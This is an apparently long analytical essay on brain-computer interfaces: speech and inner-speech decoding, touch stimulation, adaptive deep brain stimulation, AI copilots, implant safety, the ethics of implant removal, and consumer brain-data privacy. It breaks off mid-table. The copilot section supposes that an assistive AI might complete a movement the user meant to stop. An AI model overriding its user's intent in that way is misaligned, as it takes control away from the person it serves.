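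The decoder kept learning while T15 used it. It trained on about two thirds of his new sentences and was tested on the rest, and an updated version replaced the current one only if it did better on that test. T15 adapted too, by finding a way of speaking that tired him less. At roughly one bit per character, 56 words a minute is about 4.7 bits a second before accounting for errors, which is below the rate that Zheng and Meister estimate for ordinary behaviour.

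Even for T15, an eye-tracking camera sometimes works better than the implant. He could also steer a cursor with the implant by imagining hand movements. On a fine grid of small squares, this conveyed 2.9 bits a second, compared with 0.8 for the eye tracker. With larger squares, the eye tracker conveyed 2.59 bits a second and the implant 1.67. A person who needs only large buttons might reasonably prefer not to have surgery.

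Card and colleagues' system also needs cables through the skin, a cart of computers and about 20 minutes of setup each day. Paradromics is testing a fully implanted alternative with more than 400 electrodes. According to News India Times' *She lost her voice*, a wire under the skin connects the electrodes to a transmitter in the chest. The company reports that its first participant, a Michigan woman who received the implant in June 2026, has spoken with her grandchildren by phone. It quotes three of her sentences that came out without errors, too few to establish an error rate.

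### Inner speech and a way to lock the decoder

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) found in four people, including T15, that a device decoding only from motor areas can pick up words people say silently to themselves. For silent speech, this contradicts the assumption in *Superintelligence, Superintimate* that such a device leaves private thoughts, which the essay places in other regions, "untouched".

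Imagined words produced much the same pattern in the motor cortex as attempted ones, only weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance. When Kunz and colleagues trained decoders on imagined speech as well, three people produced sentences from a 50-word vocabulary with word error rates of 14 to 33 per cent. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26 to 54 per cent. That is too inaccurate for most conversations, though the participants liked being spared the effort of speaking.

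These people were imagining sentences on request. To test whether the implant also picked up unrequested inner speech, Kunz and colleagues asked two participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them how. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise during the count. When participants thought freely about topics such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. So the implant can pick up fragments of private speech in some situations, but nobody has yet used it to transcribe a train of thought.

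The researchers tested two safeguards. For decoders of attempted speech, they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, using the fact that trying to speak changes the overall level of brain activity in a way that imagining speech doesn't. This worked on recordings, but they hadn't yet tried it on live speech. For people who want to use inner speech, the second safeguard keeps the decoder locked until the person thinks of a chosen keyword. One participant tested it live, and the system correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75 per cent of the time.

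That accuracy means one mistake in 80. If the same rate held for 1,000 silent remarks a day, the system would make about 12 mistakes. A missed keyword would be a nuisance, but if the system unlocked by accident, it might read out something the user would never have said. The keyword prevents only unintended output. An operator could still store the recordings and decode them later with better software, so a user would also need a setting like the "privacy mode" in T15's system, which stopped it from saving data.

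### Stimulation that produces touch

Writing to the cortex is much cruder than reading from it. Small currents through electrodes implanted in the area that handles touch can make a person feel something on a hand that has lost sensation. People describe the feeling as pressure, tapping, warmth or tingling. Researchers can reliably control where on the hand it occurs and how strong it is, but making it feel like a particular object is harder.

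In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025), Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues let three paralysed men design their own touch sensations. A tablet showed a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast or a key. When a participant touched the picture with one hand, electrodes in his brain produced a sensation moving across the other. He could adjust four properties of the stimulation, including its strength and frequency, without knowing which control did what. Two of the men typically spent six or seven minutes on each object, and the third less than three.

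The researchers then replayed the sensations without the pictures, and the men identified the objects more often than chance would predict. A simple classifier given only the stimulation settings identified the object 34 and 37 per cent of the time for two of the men and 21 per cent for the third, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. The men performed about as well as the classifier.

The formula for bits per selection gives roughly 0.11 bits per sensation, with five objects and 37 per cent accuracy. An automatic sweep across the picture took 6.5 seconds, so the rate is about 0.02 bits a second, less than 1/200 of the rate for T15's speech. The comparison somewhat understates what touch can convey, because telling toast from a towel is a hard test. If someone could name which of five fingers the sensation was on with 90 per cent accuracy, each touch would carry about 1.65 bits.

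A little information can also be valuable if it arrives at the right moment. *Historical perspectives, challenges, and future directions of implantable brain-computer interfaces* (Chandrasekaran, Fifer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Flesher and colleagues (2021) in which artificial touch improved a person's control of a prosthetic arm. The typical time to grasp and move an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. The user no longer had to judge by eye whether the hand had made contact.

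This coupling is fully two-way because the implant reads the intended movement and writes back the resulting touch. The user decides what to pick up and can usually see whether the sensation is right. But the user learns from the sensation only that something has happened at the fingertips. Nothing in these trials comes close to sending a thought or an instruction into the brain.

### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

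Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by delivering current to a small brain region that helps control movement, often the subthalamic nucleus. Conventional devices deliver the same current all day, although symptoms change as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. Too little current leaves the patient stiff and slow, and too much can cause involuntary movements. Adaptive devices are designed to track these changes by measuring beta activity, a brain rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be stronger when patients are stiff and slow.

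The version that Medtronic sells works as follows:

1. Electrode contacts on either side of the stimulating one record the rhythm.
2. A clinician finds the frequency at which the patient's rhythm is strongest and sets one or two thresholds for its power. The clinician also sets the lowest and highest current that the patient tolerates well.
3. When the power rises above the upper threshold, the device increases the current towards the maximum.
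4. When the power falls below the lower threshold, the device reduces the current towards the minimum. Between the two, it holds the current steady.
5. The device keeps measuring as the current and the medication change the rhythm.

Suppose a patient's limits are 2 and 3 milliamps. Before the morning's first tablet, the rhythm is strong and the current climbs to 3. An hour later the drug has weakened the rhythm and the current drops towards 2, which lowers the risk that the drug and stimulation together cause involuntary movements. The current changes over minutes with two thresholds, but switches within a fraction of a second with only one.

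The main trial, which *Superintelligence, Superintimate* cites, is *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart and colleagues, 2025). It followed 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. They recorded in diaries the hours when they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements, and the trial tested whether adaptive stimulation preserved those hours. Adaptive stimulation met the target for 91 per cent of participants with two thresholds and 79 per cent with one. The single-threshold version used about 15 per cent less electrical energy. European regulators cleared the system in January 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it the following month.

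This is good evidence that such patients can switch without doing worse, but weaker evidence that adaptive stimulation is better, because the participants knew which treatment they were getting and Medtronic sponsored the trial. In a smaller study by Oehrn and colleagues (2024), the four participants did not know which treatment they were getting, and adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time they spent with their most troublesome symptom. That study's system used different brain signals from Medtronic's, so the result may not apply to Medtronic's system.

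The clinician sets a target range for the beta rhythm after listening to the patient and watching them move. Patient and clinician normally want the same result, but the rhythm is only a proxy for it. Tremor, for example, doesn't follow beta activity closely, so a device could keep the rhythm in range while the patient's hand shook. The device doesn't measure whether the patient is satisfied, so the patient would have to visit the clinic to fix this.

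Medtronic's controller adapts to the patient's state from minute to minute by comparing a number with a threshold. It doesn't learn anything about the patient, so it would respond to the same number in the same way after five years. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* calls reinforcement learning and a related search method the dominant approach in adaptive stimulation. That may describe research on how to choose settings, but it doesn't describe this controller.

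### Responsive stimulation for epilepsy

Implants that respond to seizures have a longer record. NeuroPace's RNS System won FDA approval in 2013 for adults whose seizures start in one or two places in the brain and resist medication. A doctor studies recordings of the patient's seizures and programs the device to recognise how they begin. The device then stimulates the brain whenever it detects a similar pattern.

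In the main trial (Morrell, 2011), researchers implanted the device in 191 people and randomly left the stimulation off in about half of them for the blinded period. Seizures fell by 37.9 per cent with stimulation and by 17.3 per cent without it. The second group may have improved because of the surgery or their expectations, and without that comparison the device would have looked almost twice as effective. Nair and colleagues (2020) found a median reduction of 75 per cent after nine years among the people they could still follow. By then there was no comparison group, and people who gained little may have been more likely to drop out.

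The gradual improvement is hard to explain if the device only interrupts seizures as they start. A typical device stimulates hundreds of times a day or more, mostly in response to brief abnormal activity that wouldn't have become a seizure. Repeated stimulation may slowly change the surrounding network. If so, the brain adapts more than the device, whose settings change only when a doctor reviews the recordings and reprograms it. The doctor chooses the pattern to suppress, but almost every patient shares the goal of fewer seizures.

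### Closed loops for depression

Choosing a target is harder in depression, because no single rhythm marks the condition in everybody. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, Scangos and colleagues (2021) looked for a suitable target in a 36-year-old woman whom other treatments hadn't helped. They placed temporary electrodes in several parts of her brain for ten days, stimulated each area and asked how she felt. Stimulating one area relieved her symptoms, and fast activity in her amygdala was stronger when the symptoms were worse.

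Surgeons then implanted a NeuroPace device, the kind used to treat epilepsy. When the fast activity crossed a threshold, the device stimulated the helpful area for six seconds, up to a daily limit of about 30 minutes. Her symptoms eased within two weeks and went into remission over the following months. She was the first patient in a trial designed for 12 people. One recovery doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the loop rather than from expectation, or that pulses on a fixed timetable would have worked less well.

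A second study gives some reason to ask whether the loop is necessary. Alagapan and colleagues (2023) gave constant stimulation to ten people with severe depression, and nine had improved substantially after 24 weeks. In the cases with usable data, software could distinguish the brain recordings of sick and recovered patients. The researchers suggested that doctors could use this as an objective sign of recovery when deciding whether to change the stimulation. This study had no untreated group either, but it shows that a mood signal could inform a doctor's decisions instead of controlling the stimulation automatically.

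In the first study, the researchers chose the target state based on the woman's own reports of how she felt, which are a better guide than averages from other people. But she gave those reports during ten days in hospital, and a person's idea of a good mood may change once years of depression have lifted. She also couldn't tell when the device was stimulating her brain, because the six-second pulses were too weak to feel. Such a patient has to judge the treatment by how she feels over weeks, and needs somebody who will listen if she thinks the target is wrong.

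### When an AI copilot shares control

The AI in a speech decoder works out what the user is trying to say. An AI copilot also helps carry out the user's intended action. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee, Kao and colleagues tested two copilots with three healthy people and one man with paralysis. The tests used scalp EEG instead of an implant, but the same software could assist someone with an implant.

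In the first task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets. A copilot trained by reinforcement learning combined the decoded movement with its own estimate of where the person was heading. With its help, the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. In the second task, participants moved blocks with a robotic arm, and a second copilot used a camera to locate the blocks. The paralysed man could complete this task only with the copilot's help.

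On those figures, the man's brain signals alone would have produced 10 of every 39 hits, and the other 29, about three quarters, depended on the copilot. The copilot's share is harder to estimate for the block task, because he never succeeded at it without the copilot. He chose which block to move and where to put it, but much of the skill came from the AI.

That division can still leave the action his, just as a taxi passenger chooses the destination although the driver does all the steering. Unlike the passenger, though, the man didn't name his target. The copilot inferred it from a noisy signal and from what was possible on the screen. If he had wanted to stop halfway, or to push a block off the table, a copilot trained to complete the usual task might have completed it anyway, and the unintended movement would have looked successful to an onlooker.

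Researchers could measure how much control the user has by giving the copilot brain signals from the wrong moment. A copilot that guessed at random among eight targets would pick the right one 12.5 per cent of the time. A success rate well above that would show that the copilot could find the target without the user. Researchers could also ask users to aim for unlikely targets or change their minds halfway, and count how often the copilot follows. The user sets the goal of each movement, but the designers decide which goals the copilot can recognise.

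### What the safety record can and cannot show

Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed complications from several kinds of implant. The largest study is BrainGate, whose own report is *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*. It covers 14 people with electrodes in the motor cortex between 2004 and 2021. SWITCH tested electrodes that surgeons thread into a vein in the brain. A third study followed five people who received touch stimulation for two to ten years. Dividing the number of events by the years of use gives almost the same rate for all three:

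| Study | People | Years of use, combined | Events | Events per year of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | 14 | 33.4 | 68 device-related, 6 of them serious | 2.0 |
| SWITCH | 4 | 4 | 8 mild device effects | 2.0 |
| Touch stimulation | 5 | 27 | 53 sensations that outlasted the stimulation | 2.0 |

The agreement between the three studies is meaningless because they counted different kinds of events. About half of BrainGate's were skin problems, mostly where the connector passes through the scalp. SWITCH's were all mild and included bruises and anaemia. Many came from the operation itself, so the yearly rate would probably fall if researchers followed the same people for longer. In the third study, most of the lingering sensations lasted less than ten seconds, and none was painful. They occurred about once in 23,000 stimulation trials, so someone who used the implant more would probably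 have more of them, however long ago the surgery was.

Xing and colleagues therefore refuse to rank the devices. They also warn that one patient may appear in several publications, so adding up participants across papers would overstate how many people have tested an implant. An updated decoder or a replaced part changes what the person is exposed to, and researchers who ignore this can attribute a problem to the wrong version.

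The results are fairly reassuring about the dangers doctors looked for. BrainGate had no device-related infection inside the skull. Two participants with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when they weren't taking or had interrupted their preventive medication, but both continued in the trial. In SWITCH, scans after a year showed no blocked veins. UPMC (2026), the medical centre behind part of the touch research, reports no serious adverse events in 27 combined years. But those sessions were intermittent and closely monitored, so they don't show that all-day stimulation is safe.

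Slow damage is harder to detect, because doctors can't inspect the tissue around an electrode while it is in use. Researchers who examined electrodes that had been implanted in three people for 956 to 2,130 days found worn coatings and damaged tips. How this damage related to electrical performance varied with the electrode material. A device can work well while its parts deteriorate, and it can fail for other reasons. One woman in Utrecht used a surface implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three years it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of it eventually became unreliable, although nobody found a fault in the device. Xing and colleagues consider that kind of loss a safety issue if the person has no alternative.

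Wireless connections add a risk that surgical records don't cover. Clinicians use them to adjust stimulators, and manufacturers use them to update software. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that someone who gained unauthorised access could copy private recordings or change the stimulation. Built-in limits on the implant's electrical current would reduce the possible harm but not remove it, because some patients depend on uninterrupted treatment.

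### China's approval in March 2026

In March 2026, China's medical products regulator approved Neuracle's Neural Electronic Opportunity (NEO) for clinical use. *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026) calls it the world's first invasive brain–computer interface system to get such approval. NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, so they are less invasive than the arrays in T15's cortex. NEO's developers designed it to let people with spinal cord injuries open and close a paralysed hand with a powered glove.

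Whether NEO was the first approved brain–computer interface depends on the definition. Implants like NEO turn brain activity into commands for a machine. Trials of such implants began in 1998, but Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, in *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*, had found none that were approved. The epilepsy implant also measures brain activity and turns it into an output, a pulse of current, and it had been on the American market for more than 12 years when NEO was approved. Approval makes NEO available outside trials, but it doesn't show that the system learns from its user or sends anything back to the brain.

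### Learning decoders and fixed stimulators

Most of the AI in these trials was on the reading side. T15's decoder retrained itself as he used it, and the cursor copilot had learned how to assist. The stimulators for Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and depression responded to thresholds or patterns that people had chosen, and people changed the settings when needed. The men who designed touch sensations tuned them by hand. None of these systems used AI that learned from a patient's brain and then determined on its own how to stimulate it.

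One reason is the amount of feedback available. T15 produced about 400 sentences on each day he used the system and could mark every one as right or wrong. A patient with depression might rate their mood a few times a day, and the effect of a new setting may take weeks to appear. At two weeks per setting, trying 20 settings would take 40 weeks, and the illness could change in that time. A learning controller might come to rely on a faster signal, such as a brain rhythm, which would repeat the earlier problem of the calm reading and the unpaid bill.

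Mistakes also do more harm when an implant stimulates the brain than when it reads from it. If an implant decodes the wrong word, the speaker can see it on a screen and correct it, but the wrong current can cause involuntary movements or a change of mood, and the patient may not realise that the device is responsible. This gives regulators reason to be cautious, and according to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, the FDA requires manufacturers to specify which parts of a learning algorithm may update by themselves and which need new authorisation.

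Fixed control protects patients in one respect, because a device that doesn't learn can't develop new ways of influencing them. But the threshold may not suit the patient, or may stop suiting them later, and getting it adjusted depends on the clinic and the manufacturer remaining available for as long as the implant is in use.

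## Interviews and case reports from people who lived with implants

Surgeons removed Rita Leggett's brain implant in 2013 because the company that made it had run out of money. Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, wanted to keep it. It had warned her of seizures for three years, and she had come to think of it as part of herself. Hannah Galvin, who took part in the same trial, hated her implant and was relieved when it came out. Counting only seizures and complications would miss most of this difference. Interviews can capture it, but they depend on people's memories and on who agrees to talk.

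### A device that warned and did not stimulate

NeuroVista, a company in Seattle, designed the implant for people with seizures that medication didn't control. Surgeons at three Melbourne hospitals placed it in 15 people, the first to receive such a device. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) describes electrodes on the surface of the brain, wired through the neck to a unit under the collarbone. That unit sent the recordings wirelessly to a device the patient carried.

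Kenneally (2021), in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, an article for the New Yorker, explains how the system learned to predict Leggett's seizures:

1. For the first couple of months the recordings looked so strange that the researchers almost abandoned the trial. They later realised that the brain was reacting to the surgery.
2. Once the recordings had settled down, the system collected about half a dozen of Leggett's typical seizures.
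3. The researchers tuned an algorithm to the patterns in her brain activity.
4. When the algorithm predicted a seizure, the device she carried showed a red light and beeped, about 15 minutes ahead.
5. Leggett took anti-seizure medication or went somewhere safe.

The first warning came while she was at the hairdresser, and she had time to get home to bed.

The implant read brain activity through electrodes, but it could influence that activity only through the light and the beep. The patient had to respond by taking a pill, which changed the activity the implant was recording. Patients had much more control than a stimulator would have given them, because they could ignore the advice. According to Kenneally, the predictions were remarkably effective for three of the ten people who completed the trial, including Leggett.

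### Six people with the same implant

Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, tracked down six of the participants. He and his colleagues asked them about living with epilepsy, how much control they felt they had with the implant, and whether it had changed them.

| Patient | View of their epilepsy | Effect of the implant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It interrupted life | More control and confidence |
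| 2 | Part of who they were | More confidence |
| 3 | Pretended it didn't exist | Loss of control, depression |
| 4 | Part of who they were | Ignored the warnings |
| 5 | Part of who they were | More confidence in some respects |
| 6 | An enemy | Much more confidence, a new sense of self |

Patient 6 told the interviewers that the device was "like an alien at first". She gradually got used to having it beside her day and night, and compared it to a teddy bear. She said that eventually "it became me", and that "with this device I found myself". She slept better, felt less stressed, and could bake or shower without worrying about a seizure.

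She also said that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues see as a possible sign that she had a distorted view of her abilities. Confidence in a warning system is useful only if the system is reliable, since someone who trusts it too much may take a bath just before a seizure it fails to predict. Four of the six interviewees felt more confident, but the predictions were remarkably effective for only three people in the whole trial. At least one of the four therefore relied on a less effective device, though it may still have been helpful.

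Patient 3 had the opposite experience. Before the trial she had felt strange only during a seizure. With the implant she felt sick and different from other people all the time, because the device was "always beeping and always red". She became depressed again. The interviews can't show how much of this the implant caused, and Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that such causes are hard to isolate.

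Galvin's story is similar. She told the news agency AFP, in Gulf News' *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'* (2023), that her device went off so often that she thought it was faulty. It was detecting more than 100 small seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. If each warning had started 15 minutes ahead, as Leggett's did, 100 evenly spaced seizures would have required 1,500 minutes of warnings a day, more than the 1,440 minutes in a day. The warnings would have been continuous, so even if they were accurate, they could not have helped her decide when to sit down or take a pill.

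Gilbert and colleagues don't name their interviewees, so Galvin may be Patient 3 or a second person who reacted the same way. Leggett is very probably Patient 6, since the words Kenneally quotes from her are almost the same as Patient 6's. Quotations from "Patient R" in later academic articles also match Leggett's. The literature therefore describes fewer people who merge with their implants than it seems to.

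Gilbert and colleagues suggest that researchers might turn away volunteers who already have trouble reconciling their illness with their image of themselves. They argue that this wouldn't deny those volunteers anything they were owed, because an experimental implant isn't yet a treatment. Such screening might have spared Patient 3, but it might also have excluded Patient 6, who described her epilepsy as something opposed to her that had caused her depression and anguish. These two patients rejected their illness most clearly, yet Patient 6 had the best experience and Patient 3 the worst. Six interviews are too few to establish a pattern, but they give little reason to think that screening would separate those who benefit from those who suffer.

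Better preparation, which Gilbert and colleagues also recommend, seems more promising. Doctors could warn volunteers that they may learn they are more ill than they thought, and could set the device to stay silent when its warnings are too frequent to be useful.

### Whether the device or the information changed them

Gilbert and colleagues write that Patient 6's implant fused with her body and became part of her identity. Postan (2020), in *Narrative Devices*, uses the same trial to support a different account, in which what matters is the information a device provides. In her view, a person's identity is the story they tell about who they are. They keep revising this story, and it guides what they do. A good story makes sense to the person and to others, fits the person's experience of their own body, and is one they can bear to live with.

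Information about the brain can add to that story or help explain parts of it, but Postan doesn't think it reveals a hidden true self. She distinguishes unwelcome information from harmful information. A psychiatric diagnosis, for example, may be distressing at first but later help someone understand years of confusion. Unreliable information can be harmful because a story built on it is likely to conflict with later experience.

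Postan's account, applied to these patients, explains how one device could affect them so differently. Patient 3's story about herself had left out epilepsy, and the red light made that story impossible to maintain. Patient 6's story had been full of things she couldn't safely do, and the warnings allowed her to change it. Gilbert and colleagues also mention the clash between the warnings and Patient 3's self-image, so the two accounts overlap. They differ most over Patient 6, because Postan's account doesn't require the device to have become part of her.

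An experiment could help decide between the two accounts. If the information is what matters, a wristband that gave equally good warnings should have much the same effect on its wearer, and an implant that recorded silently should have very little. Nobody has made this comparison, and the interviews provide evidence for both. Galvin hated the unit in her chest and felt that "there's somebody in my head and it's not me", which suggests that having something inside her mattered. But Leggett learned to recognise the odd feeling that precedes her seizures, and she can still recognise it now that the implant is gone. When she notices it, she takes medication, sometimes after asking her husband's opinion.

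### Why Leggett lost her implant

NeuroVista had spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, and then couldn't find enough further investment. Leggett's neurologist told her in 2013 that the company had shut down and the implant would have to come out. If the battery ran out, a wire broke or the wound became infected, the company could no longer help. By Kenneally's account, the people involved were sympathetic and let Leggett keep the implant for as long as they could. Her husband asked whether he could do anything to prevent the removal.

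Later writers describe her decision differently. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reports that Patient R was reluctant, that the couple considered a second mortgage to keep the device, and that she eventually consented. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) calls the removal non-voluntary. Both descriptions can be right, because she agreed to the operation, but the company's collapse had already made it impossible to keep a working implant, as she wanted.

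Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, report interviews with one participant over six years. With the implant, she felt more able to act and had a stronger sense of continuity in her life. After its removal, she reported lasting traumatic harm, which they link to the loss of that continuity. They call this the first reported case of its kind and potential evidence that the removal infringed her rights. They write that she was "robbed of her de novo agential capacities", the new abilities to act she had gained with the device.

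Vooijs and colleagues summarise the argument that the patient had become a "postoperative symbiotic person" who might deserve her own legal protection. A patient's consent to an implant before surgery doesn't count as this later person's consent to its removal, so doctors should ask again. The proposed rights include mental integrity and "psychological continuity", a stable sense of being in charge of one's own thoughts, emotions and behaviour.

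### Whether the removal infringed her rights

She had volunteered for an experiment that would eventually end, and Zhao and Lin accept that a participant's original consent can be fully valid. But they argue that it may not settle whether surgeons can remove the device years later, because nobody can know beforehand what it is like to depend on an implant and then lose it. Serious illness and childbirth also change people in ways they can't foresee, so Zhao and Lin limit their argument to people who have come to depend on an implant and experience it as part of how they act. They want doctors to ask these people for consent again at intervals, and to treat leaving a study and giving up an implant as separate decisions.

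This version of the argument is stronger than the one about a symbiotic person. If surgery had literally created a new person, it would be unclear why the earlier person's other agreements, such as a loan, should bind her. The case for asking again requires only that someone can learn something important after signing a form. Volunteers may also give little thought to the end of a trial when they sign up. Vooijs and colleagues quote a participant in another study who hadn't focused on the end beyond "hoping to have some relief".

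Surgical risk makes the case harder, because removing an implant carries the risks of another operation, but an implant that nobody maintains can fail or become infected. Some ethicists in Vooijs and colleagues' review think a patient may refuse removal even if the implant becomes infected, because overriding the refusal would violate the patient's bodily integrity. The right to refuse removal would have protected Leggett from an operation she didn't want, but it wouldn't have kept the device warning her once the hardware needed a repair. She also needed somebody to pay for and carry out the maintenance, and a right to that is much more demanding.

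Researchers disagree about who should support participants after a trial ends. Some argue that because participants take risks for the benefit of others, researchers shouldn't abandon those the device has helped. Opponents reply that if every trial had to guarantee lifelong support, many would never start, and future patients would lose out. This is a good reason to limit the guarantee, perhaps to participants who have clearly benefited, but it doesn't show that volunteers should bear all the consequences of a company's failure.

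The evidence of harm also comes from one person's account. Gilbert first contacted Leggett in 2015, two years after she lost the implant, so she described even her life with it from memory. Grief may have made the years with the device seem better than they were. She also met and married her husband during those years, so the implant was not the only change in her life. Cook was also a trial investigator, though that gave him no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm of removal.

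A retrospective account isn't always worse than one given at the time. Galvin told a journalist during the trial that her life was fine, but later said she had been "too young to tell the truth". Leggett's distress at losing her implant lasted, and she still wept about it when Kenneally visited her more than six years later. But she also said what she had gained from the implant was valuable and she would love to have another. By then she was free of seizures, although her story can't show how much of that was due to what she had learned from the implant.

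These details matter for the test of leaving without loss. Leggett lost warnings she hadn't had before the device, and she suffered a grief she wouldn't have felt without it. But she didn't go back to having a seizure every week or so, as she had before. Her case is good evidence that losing an implant can cause lasting distress, but it doesn't show that she would have been better off never having had one.

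### Other patients and other implants

Vooijs and colleagues searched for everything published on removing neural implants up to September 2023 and found 100 publications. Sixty-six concerned deep brain stimulation and only seven concerned brain–computer interfaces. Medical complications were a reason for partial or complete removal in 83 of the publications, and 26 mentioned a lack of benefit. These figures count publications, so they don't mean that complications caused 83 per cent of removals.

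The review is less informative about what removal is like for the patient, because most of the publications were medical and few reported the patient's view. Only three explicitly defined "explantation", and in 44 the term could mean something temporary or partial, such as changing a battery. Vooijs and colleagues also wrongly describe the NeuroVista device as stimulating the brain. This makes it seem that Leggett lost a treatment acting directly on her brain, when she had lost a source of advice.

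Some patients who lose stimulation face more immediate danger. A few people with Parkinson's disease have had life-threatening crises after surgeons removed their stimulators. They depend on the device physically, whatever they think about their identity. In a trial for obsessive-compulsive disorder, stimulation failed to relieve one woman's symptoms but made her noticeably happier, a benefit the researchers weren't aiming for, and she asked to continue.

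In interviews, people who still have their stimulators describe more ordinary experiences. Chacón Gámez, Brugger and Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, interviewed 19 Swiss patients and 17 family members. The themes they identified include "DBS improved my life", "DBS is not perfect" and "being different after DBS". They found that side effects of stimulation may alter personality, behaviour and self-perception, but that the disease and the drugs for it also greatly affect these. Changes that a family notices after surgery may therefore have begun years earlier.

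The study can't show how rare serious alienation is, because the researchers chose people to capture the widest range of experiences, not to estimate how common each one was. They also excluded anyone who lacked the psychological resilience for an interview, which may have removed some of the people who had fared worst. Gilbert has noticed a similar gap in his own work, because he sometimes stops hearing from patients whose implants turned out badly.

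Other studies found more disruption. Kenneally describes a French study from 2006 in which 65 per cent of patients saw their marriage or relationship break down within two years of successful brain surgery, and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. One patient felt like an electronic doll. Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness and struggled when it receded. If so, the treatment could disrupt a marriage by relieving the illness, even if the patient didn't feel alien.

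### When someone else can end the relation

Ian Burkhart, an American paralysed in a diving accident, also lost an implant when funding for a trial ran out. His electrodes recorded brain activity related to hand movement, and a computer used it to stimulate his forearm muscles through a sleeve. He became skilled enough to play solos in the video game *Guitar Hero*. Surgeons removed the implant in 2021, after seven and a half years. He told AFP that it was a sad time, but he had only been able to use the system in the laboratory, a couple of times a week, and his scalp had become infected. Leggett had relied on her device all day at home. Losing an implant plausibly hurts more when the person has built a daily life around it, which is also when the implant has been most useful.

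An implant that works therefore creates a risk for the person who comes to depend on it. Galvin could lose her implant without regret because it had never helped her. Leggett had taken up new activities and come to see herself differently on the assumption that the warnings would continue, and she had no power to keep them going. She could put the device aside when she wanted, as she did on her wedding day because it didn't go with her dress, but she couldn't get it back after 2013.

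This could have happened without anyone exploiting her. NeuroVista didn't profit from the removal, and its investors lost money. But the benefits lasted longer for the researchers, who kept the trial data after the participants lost their implants. Vooijs and colleagues found no publication that discussed what should happen to a patient's data when the device is removed.

Patients can lose the use of an implant because they can't afford to maintain it, even when the device is an established treatment. Vooijs and colleagues mention two people with Parkinson's disease who had severe crises because they couldn't afford emergency replacements for their stimulators. Patients can also be unable to pay for removal. The average cost of removing a deep brain stimulator was $12,729 in one study that Vooijs and colleagues reviewed, and insurers generally don't cover the removal of experimental implants.

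Trial agreements and consent forms don't usually provide for maintaining an implant after the trial, according to a BMJ blog post on Leggett's case. Asking participants for consent again before removal would let them object, but an objection would have little effect without money for maintenance. A sponsor could set that money aside before the first operation, in a fund protected from the sponsor's creditors. Even a few years of batteries and repairs would have given Leggett time to learn her own warning signs before the device stopped working.

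## Records of products on sale, the rules for them and public opinion

Anyone can now buy a simple closed-loop brain device without seeing a doctor. NextSense's Smartbuds, launched in February 2026, record EEG in the ear and play sounds intended to guide the wearer into deeper sleep. InteraXon's Muse headband changes what people hear during meditation as their brain activity changes. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that both devices change brain states as well as observing them. Nobody follows up with buyers as doctors do with trial participants, so most of the evidence comes from privacy policies, court cases and legislation. This evidence shows what companies are allowed to do and what they promise, which can differ from what they do.

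### Who gains from the recordings

The wearer gains if the device works, but there is often no proof that it does. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) cites Anna Wexler and Peter Reiner, who found little evidence that consumer EEG devices alter mental states as advertised. The maker gains the sale price and, often, recordings it can reuse. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how some developers combine such recordings with hospital data to train general-purpose brain models.

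How much the maker wants the recordings depends on how it earns its money. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who advises lawmakers, says employees of neurotechology companies have told her that their employers are now choosing a business model, though this is second-hand testimony. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), she lists the options as subscriptions, expensive devices, or cheap devices paid for by selling or exploiting customers' brain data. The choice matters to the wearer because a company that relies on subscriptions has to persuade people that the device is worth the fee, while one that relies on data mainly needs them to keep wearing it.

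Employers can gain too. Emotiv, a San Francisco company that makes EEG headsets and earbuds, says SAP used its technology to tailor staff training, Dell used it to schedule breaks, and the property company JLL used it to explore whether office layouts affect performance. Emotiv describes all three projects as experiments and opposes covert or coercive monitoring. Workers also benefit from well-timed breaks. But Alexander Kies, who studies neurotechnology at work at RWTH Aachen University, expects employers to use the technology first to prevent fatigue and later for management decisions. Workers would then find it hard to tell whether a manager was protecting or controlling them.

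### What 30 privacy policies allow

Genser and colleagues did their review for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data. They searched the internet for devices that collected neural data and were available for consumers to buy or pre-order. They left out medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it. This left 30 companies. Starting in August 2023, they wrote to each company up to three times asking for any documents that weren't on its website, and 11 replied. Two researchers coded each policy separately, and a third helped settle disagreements.

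| What the companies' policies contain | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
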